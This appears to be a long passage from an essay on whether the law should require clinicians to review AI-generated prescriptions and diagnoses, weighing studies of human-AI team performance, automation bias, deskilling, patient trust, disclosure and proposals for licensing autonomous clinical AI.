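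Suppose doctors correct 40 percent of a system's wrong prescriptions and override 5 percent of its right ones. If the system gets 20 percent of prescriptions wrong, then out of every 1,000 the doctors fix 80 of the 200 bad ones and spoil 40 of the 800 good ones. Their review lowers the error rate from 20 to 16 percent. Suppose the developer then halves the system's error rate to 10 percent. The same doctors fix 40 of the 100 bad prescriptions and spoil 45 of the 900 good ones, so their review raises the error rate from 10 to 10.5 percent.

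Review by these doctors would reduce errors only if the AI were wrong more than about 11 percent of the time. If the AI were wrong only 1 percent of the time, review would raise the error rate to more than 5 percent. For review to reduce errors at that level, the doctors would have to change fewer than about one in 250 correct prescriptions to wrong ones.

Emanuel also says in an interview with Southwick (2026), *Ezekiel Emanuel*, that the better the AI gets, the more likely it is that a doctor who corrects it is making a mistake. In the example, the share of doctors' changes that are mistakes rises from a third when the system is wrong 20 percent of the time to about 93 percent when it is wrong 1 percent of the time. This assumes that doctors don't adapt. Doctors who knew that a system was nearly always right would probably override it less often but also catch fewer of its mistakes.

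The formula also counts every error equally. At an AI error rate of 10 percent, the doctors fix 40 prescriptions and introduce errors into 45. If the 40 errors they fixed were blood thinners prescribed to people taking ibuprofen, and the 45 they introduced were changes to a slightly less convenient drug, review would be well worth having. At these rates, review reduces total harm whenever the average mistake doctors fix is more than 1.125 times as harmful as the average mistake they add.

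The formula also simplifies by treating each output as either right or wrong. The woman with atrial fibrillation fears a stroke more than a bleed, and the right treatment depends partly on her preferences. A doctor who changes the recommendation after asking her hasn't made a mistake, although a panel grading the doctor against a guideline might count it as one. The formula also leaves out the doctor's time and the neighbor's two-month wait.

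### Doctors with AI compared with AI alone

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured how well people alone, AI alone, and the two together performed. A person made the final decision in more than 95 percent of the combined systems, which makes them fairly similar to clinician review. At least 20 of the experiments were in medicine, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). The table gives the differences in performance, measured in standard deviations.

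| Comparison | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI against person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Person with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, when AI was better than the person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, when the person was better than AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

AI improved people's performance, but when the AI was already better than they were, their involvement made the results worse. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task can also tell when to ignore the AI. Cabrera and colleagues tested an AI system that was 73 percent accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People working alone scored 55 percent on the reviews and 81 percent on the birds. With the AI's help, they scored 69 percent on the reviews, which was worse than the AI alone, and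 90 percent on the birds, which was better than either alone. The AI was equally accurate in both tasks, so the difference came from the people checking it.

*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that the relevant question for clinical practice is whether doctors do better with AI than without it. That is the right question for a clinic deciding whether to give its doctors the software. But a rule requiring clinician review would also apply where the software could act alone, and in those cases the doctor has to be compared with the software.

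In medicine the evidence is similar but less conclusive. In 2025, Liu and colleagues reviewed 52 studies of clinicians working with AI. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports that AI generally improved the clinicians' performance, but that the teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. On average, the teams did no better than AI alone. This result doesn't show that they did worse, so the review supports removing the doctor less strongly than the 106 experiments do.

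Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, discuss a randomized trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Access to the language model GPT-4 made little difference to their diagnostic reasoning scores, which were 76 percent with it and 74 percent without it. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

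They might have done better with practice. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) points out that many participants in such studies had never used an advanced generative AI system. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (2025), Berger, Burton and colleagues re-examined the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues had collected and found that most gave people little chance to learn. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, and nobody told the participants afterwards which answers had been right.

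When participants got this feedback along with explanations of the AI's answers, people and AI together tended to do better than the better of the two alone, by 0.30 standard deviations. When participants got explanations without feedback, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31. The 0.30 figure is uncertain, and no experiment directly compared feedback with no feedback, so other differences between the experiments could explain the gap. The result is still plausible, because an explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing to someone who never learns that it was wrong.

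Doctors in clinics often don't find out either. If the woman's doctor overrides the software and gives her no blood thinner, she may not have a stroke for years, or ever. The doctor could make the same mistake with dozens of patients and see no sign of it.

### Accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Automation bias lowers *c*, because doctors who accept the machine's output without enough scrutiny miss its mistakes. One study gives enough detail to put numbers into the formula. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists thought was a new AI product. In the main set of 40 mammograms, the researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that readers at each level of experience rated correctly, from which *c*, *w* and the error rate follow:

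| Radiologists | Wrong suggestions corrected (*c*) | Right suggestions overridden (*w*) | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19.8% | 20.3% | 38% |
| Moderately experienced | 24.8% | 18.7% | 36% |
| Very experienced | 45.5% | 17.7% | 29% |

The suggestions alone were wrong 30 percent of the time. Two of the three groups made the results worse, and the very experienced radiologists barely improved them. All three groups overrode good suggestions far more often than the 5 percent in the earlier example. But a product this inaccurate might never reach a clinic, and some of the disagreements may have been between neighboring categories, which wouldn't always change a patient's treatment.

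Other trials found that bad advice misleads trained people too. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial in Lahore, Pakistan, by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues. In the trial, 44 physicians took a 20-hour course on AI that taught them to evaluate its answers, then worked on six written cases. Physicians whose AI gave accurate advice throughout scored 84.9 percent, and those whose AI had planted errors in three cases scored 73.3 percent. In one of those three cases, the AI attributed a woman's drooping eyelids to the wrong nerve disease and cited a test result that the physicians had never received. Because all the physicians took the course, the trial can't show how much it helped.

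In a 2023 study of 457 US clinicians by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, diagnostic accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when the AI was systematically biased. Showing the clinicians which parts of the X-ray the AI had used did little to help. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check, which is when patients most need a second opinion.

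Automation bias has already led doctors to give people like the woman's neighbor drugs they didn't need. According to *Black Box Warning*, when computers wrongly read heart recordings as atrial fibrillation, clinicians accepted the reading about a quarter of the time. In 10 percent of the cases, patients got unnecessary blood thinners or drugs to control heart rhythm. Clinicians apparently rejected the other three-quarters or so of the wrong readings, which is much better than the radiologists did. A doctor can look at the heart recording and see whether the computer was right.

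Doctors also make the opposite mistake of rejecting a machine's advice even when it is known to be more accurate than their own judgment. This tendency, called algorithm aversion, raises *w*. Medical Economics reports that about three-quarters of studies on algorithm aversion find it, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts. In a randomized study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, the AI was more accurate than 78 percent of them on one standard measure, but its help didn't improve their average accuracy. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports that the researchers attribute this to the radiologists giving the AI's output too little weight.

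Warning doctors about one of these mistakes may lead them to make more of the other. If a hospital tells them to be more skeptical of the software, they may catch more of its errors but also reject more of its good advice. Whether that helps patients depends on how often the software is wrong, which the doctors may not know.

### Losing the skill to check

Reviewers may also get worse at spotting errors as they come to depend on the software. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues, which Zhou (2025) summarizes in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. Four Polish centers introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies that doctors did without the AI, 795 in the three months before it arrived and 648 in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth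 that can become cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

Zhou urges caution, since the researchers didn't randomly assign exposure to AI, and the two groups of patients differed in sex and use of sedation. The researchers adjusted for these differences, but others may remain. They also didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the colon, which affects how much they find. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy didn't change. The study is a reason to take loss of skill seriously, but it doesn't prove that AI causes it, or that it would happen to a doctor who reviews prescriptions.

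Patients may still gain overall. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomized trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 percent of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7 percent without it. But doctors who review the AI's output need their own skill every day to notice its mistakes. Some loss of that skill might be acceptable if they needed it only when the AI was off. Emanuel also told Southwick that hospitals will need doctors who can manage without AI during power cuts and cyberattacks.

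### Trials in which people and AI worked well together

Some of the best results come from breast cancer screening, where hospitals have used AI to decide how much human attention each patient gets. In a Swedish trial called MASAI, AI sorted mammograms by risk. One radiologist read the low- and intermediate-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in standard screening, and cut radiologists' reading work by 44 percent. False alarms didn't rise significantly. Cancers that appeared between screenings, some of which screening had missed, were 12 percent less common, though the difference wasn't statistically significant, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

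Another screening study, ScreenTrustCAD, added AI as an independent third reader. The two radiologists couldn't see its results, so it couldn't sway them. Any scan the AI gave a high enough risk score went to a joint discussion, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This worked better than the conventional approach. MASAI didn't test AI alone, so it can't show that radiologists improve on it. In ScreenTrustCAD, Dembrower and colleagues found that AI alone detected 246 cancers, almost as many as the 250 that two radiologists detected. Both studies show that a hospital can get more from the same doctors by changing what they look at and when.

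Doctors and AI can also write well together. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, 30 health professionals judged the medical validity of explanations about end-of-life care. An estimated 85.4 percent of AI drafts revised by a physician scored 4 or higher, compared with 64.6 percent of explanations by physicians alone and 53.3 percent by AI alone. This was a small study of invented scenarios at one center, but it fits the finding by Vaccaro and colleagues that combining people with AI helped more when the task was to create something than when it was to choose between options, and approving a prescription is closer to choosing.

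In the largest recent trial in ordinary care, the AI checked the clinician rather than the other way round. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) covered 9,691 patients at 16 Kenyan clinics run by the company Penda Health. The patients were treated by clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and see patients on their own. The researchers randomly assigned 52 of the officers to use AI Consult, which read their notes as they worked and raised a red alert for anything it classified as incorrect or harmful. The other 51 worked without it.

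Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients whose officer had AI and 2.0 percent of the rest. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. The AI did improve the officers' written diagnoses and treatment plans. Devex reports that an earlier study of nearly 40,000 visits at Penda's clinics found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors with AI.

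The officers' responses to the red alerts matter more for premise 5. Experts reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and judged the AI's advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 91.8 percent. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5 percent of cases, partly in 57.3 percent and not at all in 23.2 percent. The experts thought the officers' response was justified in only 28.4 percent. These figures suggest that people who make the final decision often make it badly, but they don't give a value for *w*, because the AI was commenting on someone else's plan.

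Some alerts helped. One clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had led her to catch a baby's heart defect, which she "would have missed on any other day". She had heard an odd sound through her stethoscope. The AI made her take it seriously, and she referred the baby to a specialist.

### The JAMA essay and its critics

In their August 2026 *JAMA* essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argue that care from a doctor with AI may not always be the best available. They note that the physician Robert Wachter had called AI-only care medicine's "economy class", but they think it is likely to become the better option for cognitive work, such as diagnosis and managing chronic disease.

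Their claim that doctors make the result worse once AI is better at a task rests mainly on the 106 experiments and the 52-study review. To show that AI is overtaking doctors, they cite research published since January 2024, including these comparisons, which Medical Economics describes:

- Physicians judged Google's AMIE system better than doctors at taking a history in 159 simulated consultations. For example, they approved of how it drew out the patient's complaint 97 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for doctors.
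- OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60 percent of 377 complex cases. Twenty internists did so in 15.9 percent of a subset of 302.
- A Microsoft system diagnosed 56 difficult cases correctly about four times as often as doctors, at 19.1 percent lower cost per case. The doctors worked without colleagues, textbooks or the internet.

Most of this evidence comes from simulations and written cases, as the essay acknowledges. A written case usually contains the facts that matter, but nobody has told the woman's clinic about the ibuprofen. In the Microsoft comparison, doctors also had to work without things they normally use. One of the exceptions is a 2023 trial with real patients, who had diabetes and were adjusting their insulin. Those who used a voice-based AI reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 under standard care. That is impressive, but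 adjusting one drug against regular blood sugar readings is a much narrower task than diagnosing someone.

The models in many of these studies are out of date, and current ones would probably do better on the same cases. But the essay sets aside a review of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of them used older versions of ChatGPT, and epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) points out that the models the essay relies on have since been replaced too. The essay also exempts radiology, where AI alone hasn't reliably beaten doctors, and acknowledges studies in which doctors matched or beat AI, including one on diagnosing intermittent atrial fibrillation.

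Three of the four authors have commercial interests. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI primary care company, and his father, Vinod, has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* reports that Emanuel is a venture partner at a firm that invests in health care, and criticizes *JAMA*'s press release for calling the essay a peer-reviewed study rather than an opinion piece. These interests are a good reason to check which studies the essay leaves out, but they don't make its evidence wrong. The doctors who want to keep review also have an interest in the result.

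John Whyte of the AMA replied that some of the studies were only simulations and some contradicted the essay's conclusion, according to IT之家's *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026), a Chinese report based on *Wired*'s coverage. He cited a February 2026 study in which most people struggled to get the medical advice they needed from a chatbot. He also said that medicine "is not a collection of tasks". Like his similar remark that medicine is an art, this doesn't address the essay's claim about outcomes.

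Wachter partly agrees with the essay. He accepts that AI will often outperform doctors when given the right facts, and that doctors may then get in the way. But he points to an Oxford study, apparently the one Whyte cited, in which AI diagnosed much less accurately when ordinary people described the case than when it received the written version. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply in Wachter (2026), *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, that the people in the study were describing someone else's symptoms. A person might read "the worst headache of my life" and type that the headache was bad, which a real patient wouldn't do. The objection is reasonable, but AMIE's patients were actors too, and real patients leave things out for their own reasons.

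Their better evidence is a study by Zeltzer and colleagues of 461 real virtual visits. An AI system questioned each patient in a chat and recommended treatment. The physicians could see its recommendations, but reviewers rated the physicians' decisions lower than the AI's. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* notes that the visits were for simple complaints, mainly respiratory and urinary, that the AI's confidence was too low for it to recommend anything in 21 percent of cases, and that the reviewers weren't properly blinded. Despite these limits, the study is the closest thing to a direct test of premise 5 in real care.

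*Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"* makes the most useful criticism. Hospitals have spent decades measuring whether doctors follow recommended steps, and have learned that following more of them doesn't always make patients healthier. Most of the studies in the essay measure steps of this kind, such as taking a history or choosing a test. Ranji's example is the Kenyan trial, in which AI improved the paperwork but not the rate of treatment failure.

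The example doesn't settle the matter, because Emanuel could say that the officers ignored good advice. But he can't claim the trial as support either, because it didn't test what would have happened if the AI had acted alone. To find out, researchers would have to let AI treat some patients without a doctor and compare their health with that of patients whose doctor reviewed the AI's decisions. Emanuel agrees that such studies are needed, and told Southwick that the lack of rules on regulation, liability and payment is holding them back.

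### What a reviewer needs

Regulators rely heavily on clinician review. Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Clinician in the loop* that it is a flawed safeguard because it assumes that doctors can look after patients and reliably catch the errors of complex software at the same time. In their example, a specialist thinks a lump in a patient's thyroid is a harmless cyst, but the AI flags it as probable cancer. Accepting the flag is easier for her even if she still thinks the lump is harmless, because if she rejects it, she has to document her reasons, reassure the patient and take the blame if the AI was right. But if she accepts it, the patient may have a needless biopsy.

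Price (2026), in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, reaches a similar conclusion from a legal perspective. He describes growing research showing that clinicians are poorly prepared to ensure that AI works for each patient. He wants performance standards that account for how much reviewers and their circumstances vary. On this view, a regulator shouldn't approve software on the assumption that doctors will fix its mistakes unless there is evidence that they do.

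Review is more likely to work if the doctor knows something that the software doesn't. A doctor who talks to the woman, even in a two-minute phone call, may learn about the ibuprofen. A doctor who only reads the prepared order sees the same record as the software and will miss the ibuprofen for the same reason. Spending more time on that record wouldn't help much.

The doctor also needs enough time to use what she knows. If she has half an hour to review sixty prepared orders, she can spend 30 seconds on each, which is too little to open the record, let alone call anyone. Under Utah's draft law, review by an overloaded or rushed clinician would not count. A clinic that uses AI to see more patients per doctor could easily leave its doctors too little time for review.

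Doctors need the authority to reject the AI's advice, and rejecting it should take no more effort than accepting it. But the Kenyan officers were free to ignore the AI, and often ignored it without good reason. They might have used that freedom better if they had later learned which of their decisions turned out well. A clinic could give its reviewers this feedback every month, at least for problems that show up quickly, such as bleeding.

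Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard, whose team ran the study of 227 radiologists, proposes that doctors stop reviewing everything. AI would handle the cases it is confident about, and clinicians would handle the rest, seeing the AI's opinion only when they are unsure. This would save their attention for the patients most likely to need it. But it depends on the AI detecting when it might be wrong, and software that had no record of the ibuprofen could still be very confident in its assessment of the woman. Toma and Yusupov also object that doctors who see only the hardest cases will lose the skills they built on the easy ones.

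In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues found 140 studies of people working with AI in health care. Most were about interpreting diagnostic tests. Fewer were about choosing treatment, where a doctor who knows the patient might add the most.

### When the review is a formality

The physicians Parsons and Rodman accept that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis, but argue that a clinician must still weigh the patient's circumstances, accept the risk and take responsibility for the outcome of treatment, according to *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026). This is a good argument for having a doctor talk to the woman about strokes and bleeds, but it doesn't support having a doctor approve her prescription in five seconds, because that doctor hasn't weighed anything.

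The woman probably can't tell which kind of doctor she has. If her clinic says that a doctor reviews every prescription, she will reasonably assume that the doctor thought about hers. If the doctor approved it without thinking, her trust in the review is misplaced, even if the software chose the right drug. Her trust also fails Baier's test, because it probably wouldn't survive her learning how the clinic works.

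Her mistake could hurt her, because a patient who thinks a doctor has reviewed her case has less reason to ask the pharmacist whether the new tablets are safe with ibuprofen. If the clinic had told her that software chose the drug and nobody had checked it, she might have been more careful. Researchers could test this by telling some patients that a doctor had reviewed their prescription and others that no one had, then comparing how much each group volunteers about what they take.

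A patient may still have good reason to trust her doctor for choosing good software and monitoring its results. But that is trust in how the clinic runs the system, and the clinic should say so instead of telling her that a doctor reviewed her case.

A clinic can test whether its review deserves patients' trust by mixing orders with planted errors, written for invented patients, into the ones its doctors check, then counting how many errors they catch and how many good orders they change. If they catch only one error in five, as the least experienced radiologists did, the statement "a doctor reviews every prescription" is true but will lead most patients to expect far more protection than they get.

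## Whether trust justifies a legal requirement

Premise 6 is that the law should require every clinic to keep clinician review. A clinic might choose to keep it without such a law, for instance after planting errors in the orders its doctors check and finding that they catch most of them. But the law doesn't require everything that is valuable. Patients benefit from kind surgeons, for example, yet no state fines surgeons for being brusque. So the value of trust and accountability isn't enough to establish that clinician review should be legally required.

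Hirmiz (2024), in *The Ethical Implications of AI in Healthcare*, argues that clinicians owe patients compassion, recognition, communication, respect for their autonomy and an effort to create trust. AI can provide these only to a limited extent, so Hirmiz recommends that medicine aim for AI that assists clinicians. This is a good reason for a hospital to keep its doctors. A government that wants to forbid replacing them with AI also has to show that hospitals and patients would otherwise choose badly or harm other people by their choices.

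### What might go wrong without a requirement

A patient can't test a prescribing system before she relies on it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) acknowledges in an August 2026 discussion paper that some users may not recognize incorrect outputs and may be harmed by relying on them, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026).

Patients can't judge drugs either, so regulators require testing and, for many drugs, a prescription as well. A blood thinner that has passed its trials still needs a prescription because a trial can't show whether it suits a particular patient. Prescription law is therefore already a requirement of the kind the doctors' associations want. When evidence shows that people can use a drug safely without a doctor, regulators may let shops sell it, as they did with ibuprofen. The comparison supports a requirement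 that regulators can lift for one kind of decision at a time.

Hospitals also have a financial reason to remove doctors. Robert Wachter, who runs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, says in Tradeoffs' *We Can't Afford All These Humans* (2026) that health care has long met new demands by hiring more people, and that its leaders can no longer afford them all. Patients with good insurance could insist on a doctor or go elsewhere, but those on Medicaid, the public insurance program for Americans with low incomes, often couldn't. In *The Last Thing US Healthcare Needs Is an AI Takeover* (2026), Sariahmed and Shi, two doctors who treat poor patients, oppose states partnering with AI firms to run Medicaid. They say the firms promoting this have little record of serving people on Medicaid and would gain more control over those patients' care.

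But a law requiring review wouldn't pay for the reviewers. A clinic with too few doctors could comply by giving each of them more orders to sign. If lawmakers want poor patients to keep seeing doctors, Medicaid paying doctors enough to offer the appointments would be more effective.

One careless provider could also damage trust in all the others. Emanuel, who wants autonomous AI, told Southwick that people tend to forgive "death by human" more readily than "death by machine". Suppose a clinic saves $100,000 a year by dropping review, but this creates a risk of scandal with an expected cost of $5,000 to each of 100 clinics, including itself. The total expected cost is $500,000, but the clinic bears only $5,000 of it and so still profits from dropping review. Such harm to others is a standard reason for regulation.

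The risk that scandals will reduce patients' trust is a reason to regulate whatever causes the scandals. If patients lose trust because software injures people or because clinics hide its role, testing and disclosure address the problem more directly than requiring doctors' signatures. A signature requirement would also do nothing to prevent a scandal about doctors who sign without reading.

### What a requirement could cost

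If software treats a condition better than doctors do, a law that puts doctors in charge will leave some patients sicker. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* notes the American College of Physicians' position that AI "should be limited to a supportive role in clinical decision-making". Taken literally, that limit would apply even to tasks that software clearly performed more safely. The best reply is that few studies have shown such an advantage in real care, which is a good reason for a requirement now but not for a permanent one.

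Some patients have no clinician to see. Alon Bergman, a health policy researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, told Penn LDI, the university's health economics institute, that AI can help existing doctors see only so many more patients, and that the extra volume can worsen burnout. He thinks only systems working with little or no supervision can make up a shortage of tens of thousands of physicians.

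The woman's neighbor, who has a two-month wait, is one of the people who would benefit. Suppose patients like him have a 4.5 percent chance of a stroke each year, and a blood thinner prevents two-thirds of these strokes but causes a serious bleed in 1.2 percent of patients a year. If 10,000 of them wait two months for a doctor's approval, about 50 more will have a stroke and 20 fewer will have a serious bleed. If strokes and bleeds are equally bad, the doctors' review has to prevent at least 30 serious injuries in this group to make up for the delay. Review causes almost no delay for patients whose doctor can approve the order the same afternoon, so it has much less harm to offset.

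Supporters of a legal requirement worry that a stopgap would become permanent, since a state that lets software treat people in a county without doctors has less reason to find doctors for it. Local hospitals may also struggle to supervise the software. According to 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight*, the American Hospital Association told the FDA that smaller, rural and safety-net hospitals may lack the staff and technical resources to manage complex AI. These are good reasons for outside monitoring and an expiry date on any exemption, but weaker reasons to refuse treatment now to someone who has no doctor.

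Other patients might prefer software even if seeing a doctor were free. A competent adult may refuse a blood thinner altogether, so it seems strange to forbid her to take one on the advice of a well-tested system. But the law gives patients a much stronger right to refuse treatment than to obtain it, which is why she can't simply buy the drug. Price may also influence the choice. Wachter imagines a human psychiatrist who costs $300 an hour and an AI one that costs $20 a month. Someone who chooses the AI at those prices may prefer it only to having no care. Lawmakers could separate patients who prefer software from those who can't afford a doctor by letting patients waive review when a doctor is available at the same price.

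Critics also suspect doctors of protecting their own work. Wachter gives physicians' "pretty good lobbies" as one reason AI won't replace them soon. But companies and investors lobby too, so a more useful test of a rule is whether it lets any competent person do the review. If pharmacists caught as many errors in blood-pressure prescription renewals as physicians did, a rule that still required a physician would be hard to defend as protection for patients.

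### Medicine's economy class

Wachter predicts that health care will probably develop a basic level of service "akin to coach on an airplane". It would be safe, generally effective and convenient, but not very personal. AI would manage vaccinations and many chronic diseases, while people who could afford a better insurance plan, or pay out of pocket, would see a human. Wachter doesn't find this especially troubling, because many people with poor insurance now can't see a primary care doctor and end up in the emergency room.

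Whether a patient gains from AI care depends on the care she has today. Someone who now goes to the emergency room for high blood pressure would gain a lot. A Medicaid patient who lost her family doctor to a cheaper AI service would lose something even if her blood pressure stayed the same. Patients who have several illnesses, or who find it hard to describe their symptoms to a computer, could lose more.

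Companies and hospitals would probably gain, and they might not share the savings. Wachter says that if AI note-taking saved his doctors a few minutes, his hospital would probably keep the money or add a patient to the schedule. Sariahmed and Shi go further and argue that higher productivity almost always moves wealth upward. They are right to ask who profits, but treatment that enriches a company could still keep the neighbor from having a stroke.

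Requiring clinician review wouldn't abolish the two classes, because richer patients would have a doctor who knew them, while many poorer patients would have one who only signed off on the AI's work. The airline comparison suggests a better aim. Passengers in coach have less room, but they have the same pilots and safety rules as everyone else on the plane. Lawmakers could likewise give both classes of patients the same safety standards, the same rights to compensation and a way to reach a person. But personal attention can matter much more than legroom, so every patient should get it for some decisions.

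### A right to a human and a right to know

The ethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argued in 2020 that patients should have a right to refuse diagnosis and treatment planning by AI. Their reasons were that physicians help patients form and act on their values, that AI systems can be biased and opaque, and that patients may reasonably worry about AI's future effects on society. A patient who refused for the last reason wouldn't have to show that the AI would treat her badly.

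With a right to refuse AI, patients who want a human could have one without making others wait. But the right depends on a clinician being available to take over. If nine in ten patients accepted AI, a clinic might keep so few doctors that the tenth waited for months. Wachter also wonders what patients would choose if human care added $5,000 a year to the cost of insurance. For the right to be meaningful, the law would therefore need to set a maximum wait and ban extra charges. The right would also not establish who is accountable when AI injures a patient who accepted it.

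Patients can refuse AI only if they know about it. In *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose*, a *Michigan Law Review* article, Rodriguez (2026) imagines a patient whose trusted doctor tells her a scan shows no tumor. Weeks later she discovers that an algorithm the doctor never mentioned had ruled out cancer. Rodriguez argues that the doctor should have told her, citing *Canterbury v. Spence*, a 1972 case in which a federal appeals court required doctors to disclose what a reasonable patient would consider significant. Courts already care who makes a medical judgment when a different surgeon operates, a trainee takes part or a hospital sends a scan elsewhere for reading.

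Rodriguez proposes an "Algorithmic Disclosure Rule", which would require telling patients when AI meaningfully participates in diagnosis or treatment. The rule wouldn't require anyone to explain how the system works. It also wouldn't let patients veto the AI or insist on a human-only alternative.

Disclosure could reduce trust, as it did when readers saw advertisements for doctors who used AI. This loss of trust is acceptable if the earlier trust depended on patients not knowing about the AI. Disclosure also helps accountability, because an injured patient would know to ask about the software. But a patient who objected to the AI might have no alternative but to refuse the scan. The rule would therefore be much more useful alongside the right that Ploug and Holm propose.

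### Oversight that depends on risk and evidence

The AMA has itself moved toward judging AI systems by their results. Bruce (2026), in *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*, reports that the association published a framework in October that requires evidence before AI agents are given clinical authority. The framework is hard to reconcile with the AMA's June policy against autonomous decision-makers, unless the authority an agent can earn never includes the final decision.

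*Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents* (Bisson, Voelker and colleagues, 2026) proposes deciding in advance when a person must step in, such as before a high-risk or irreversible treatment, and recording who that person was so that someone could later explain the decision. Choosing these cases in advance would focus doctors' attention on the patients with the most to lose. But a system may class a risky case as low-risk, as with the woman's unrecorded ibuprofen.

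### Licensing an AI system

Wachter and Emanuel disagree about whether AI-only care will be second-rate, but they agree on how to introduce it. With Bergman, they published *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026) in *JAMA* in the spring. Bergman described to Penn LDI how the plan would work in a rural clinic that had lost most or all of its physicians:

1. **Exams:** the system would have to score at or above the median of recent human test-takers on all three steps of the US medical licensing exam, and pass any relevant specialty exams.
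2. **Supervised practice:** it would treat a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed its cases, much as they supervise a new doctor.
3. **A limited license:** it might take histories and recommend next steps in that clinic, but not prescribe without a clinician.
4. **Renewal:** the license would expire after one or two years, and monitoring would continue throughout.

A new federal office would certify the systems, and states couldn't set a lower standard of competence. In Bergman's example, the woman would still need a clinician to approve her blood thinner, so the proposal is more cautious than Utah's pilot.

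The supervised period is probably a better test than the exams, because real patients leave things out. Bergman also warns hospitals not to rely on a vendor's figures, because good results reported by a vendor may not hold for a hospital's own patients. He cites a widely used system for predicting sepsis as an example.

Someone still has to answer for a licensed system's mistakes, and Bergman gives much of the responsibility to the institution that deploys it. An earlier licensing proposal by Eric Bressman and colleagues divided liability according to the AI's autonomy. Medical Dialogues' *From Software to Practitioner* reports that the supervising clinician and institution would be liable for restricted or high-risk functions, and developers for lower-risk work that the AI did with some autonomy. Regulators could also suspend a system's license. But some patients might take "licensed" to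 mean that the software owed them a doctor's loyalty.

Some groups want states to issue the licenses. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which writes model laws for state legislators, proposes a *Clinical AI Services Act* that would create a new, independent class of AI provider and treat autonomous clinical AI as a professional service rather than a federally regulated device. The Cicero Institute's similar model bill would require insurance equivalent to malpractice cover. The institute argues that without licensing, insurers have no way to pay for autonomous AI care, so companies sell it for cash and exclude vulnerable patients. That is a good argument for paying for safe systems, but it doesn't show that 50 states could test them well. Bergman would rather have states regulate supervision and insurance coverage, and leave competence to the federal government. The AMA opposes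 licensing AI as a physician at all.

### The FDA's discussion paper

The FDA may end up testing AI systems somewhat like doctors without licensing them. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reports that the agency's August paper raises the possibility of a "competency-based approach". The paper covers medical devices that use generative AI and suggests grading their functions on two scales.

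The activity scale starts with information that directs no action, such as a heart-risk score. It then moves through strongly worded advice, such as a recommendation to seek emergency care, to supervised action and finally fully autonomous action. The other scale measures how bad it would be to rely on a wrong output. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat would count as less risky than autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Adding "talk to your doctor" wouldn't necessarily make advice less directive. Systems for patients might face tighter controls than those for clinicians because patients are less able to spot errors, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

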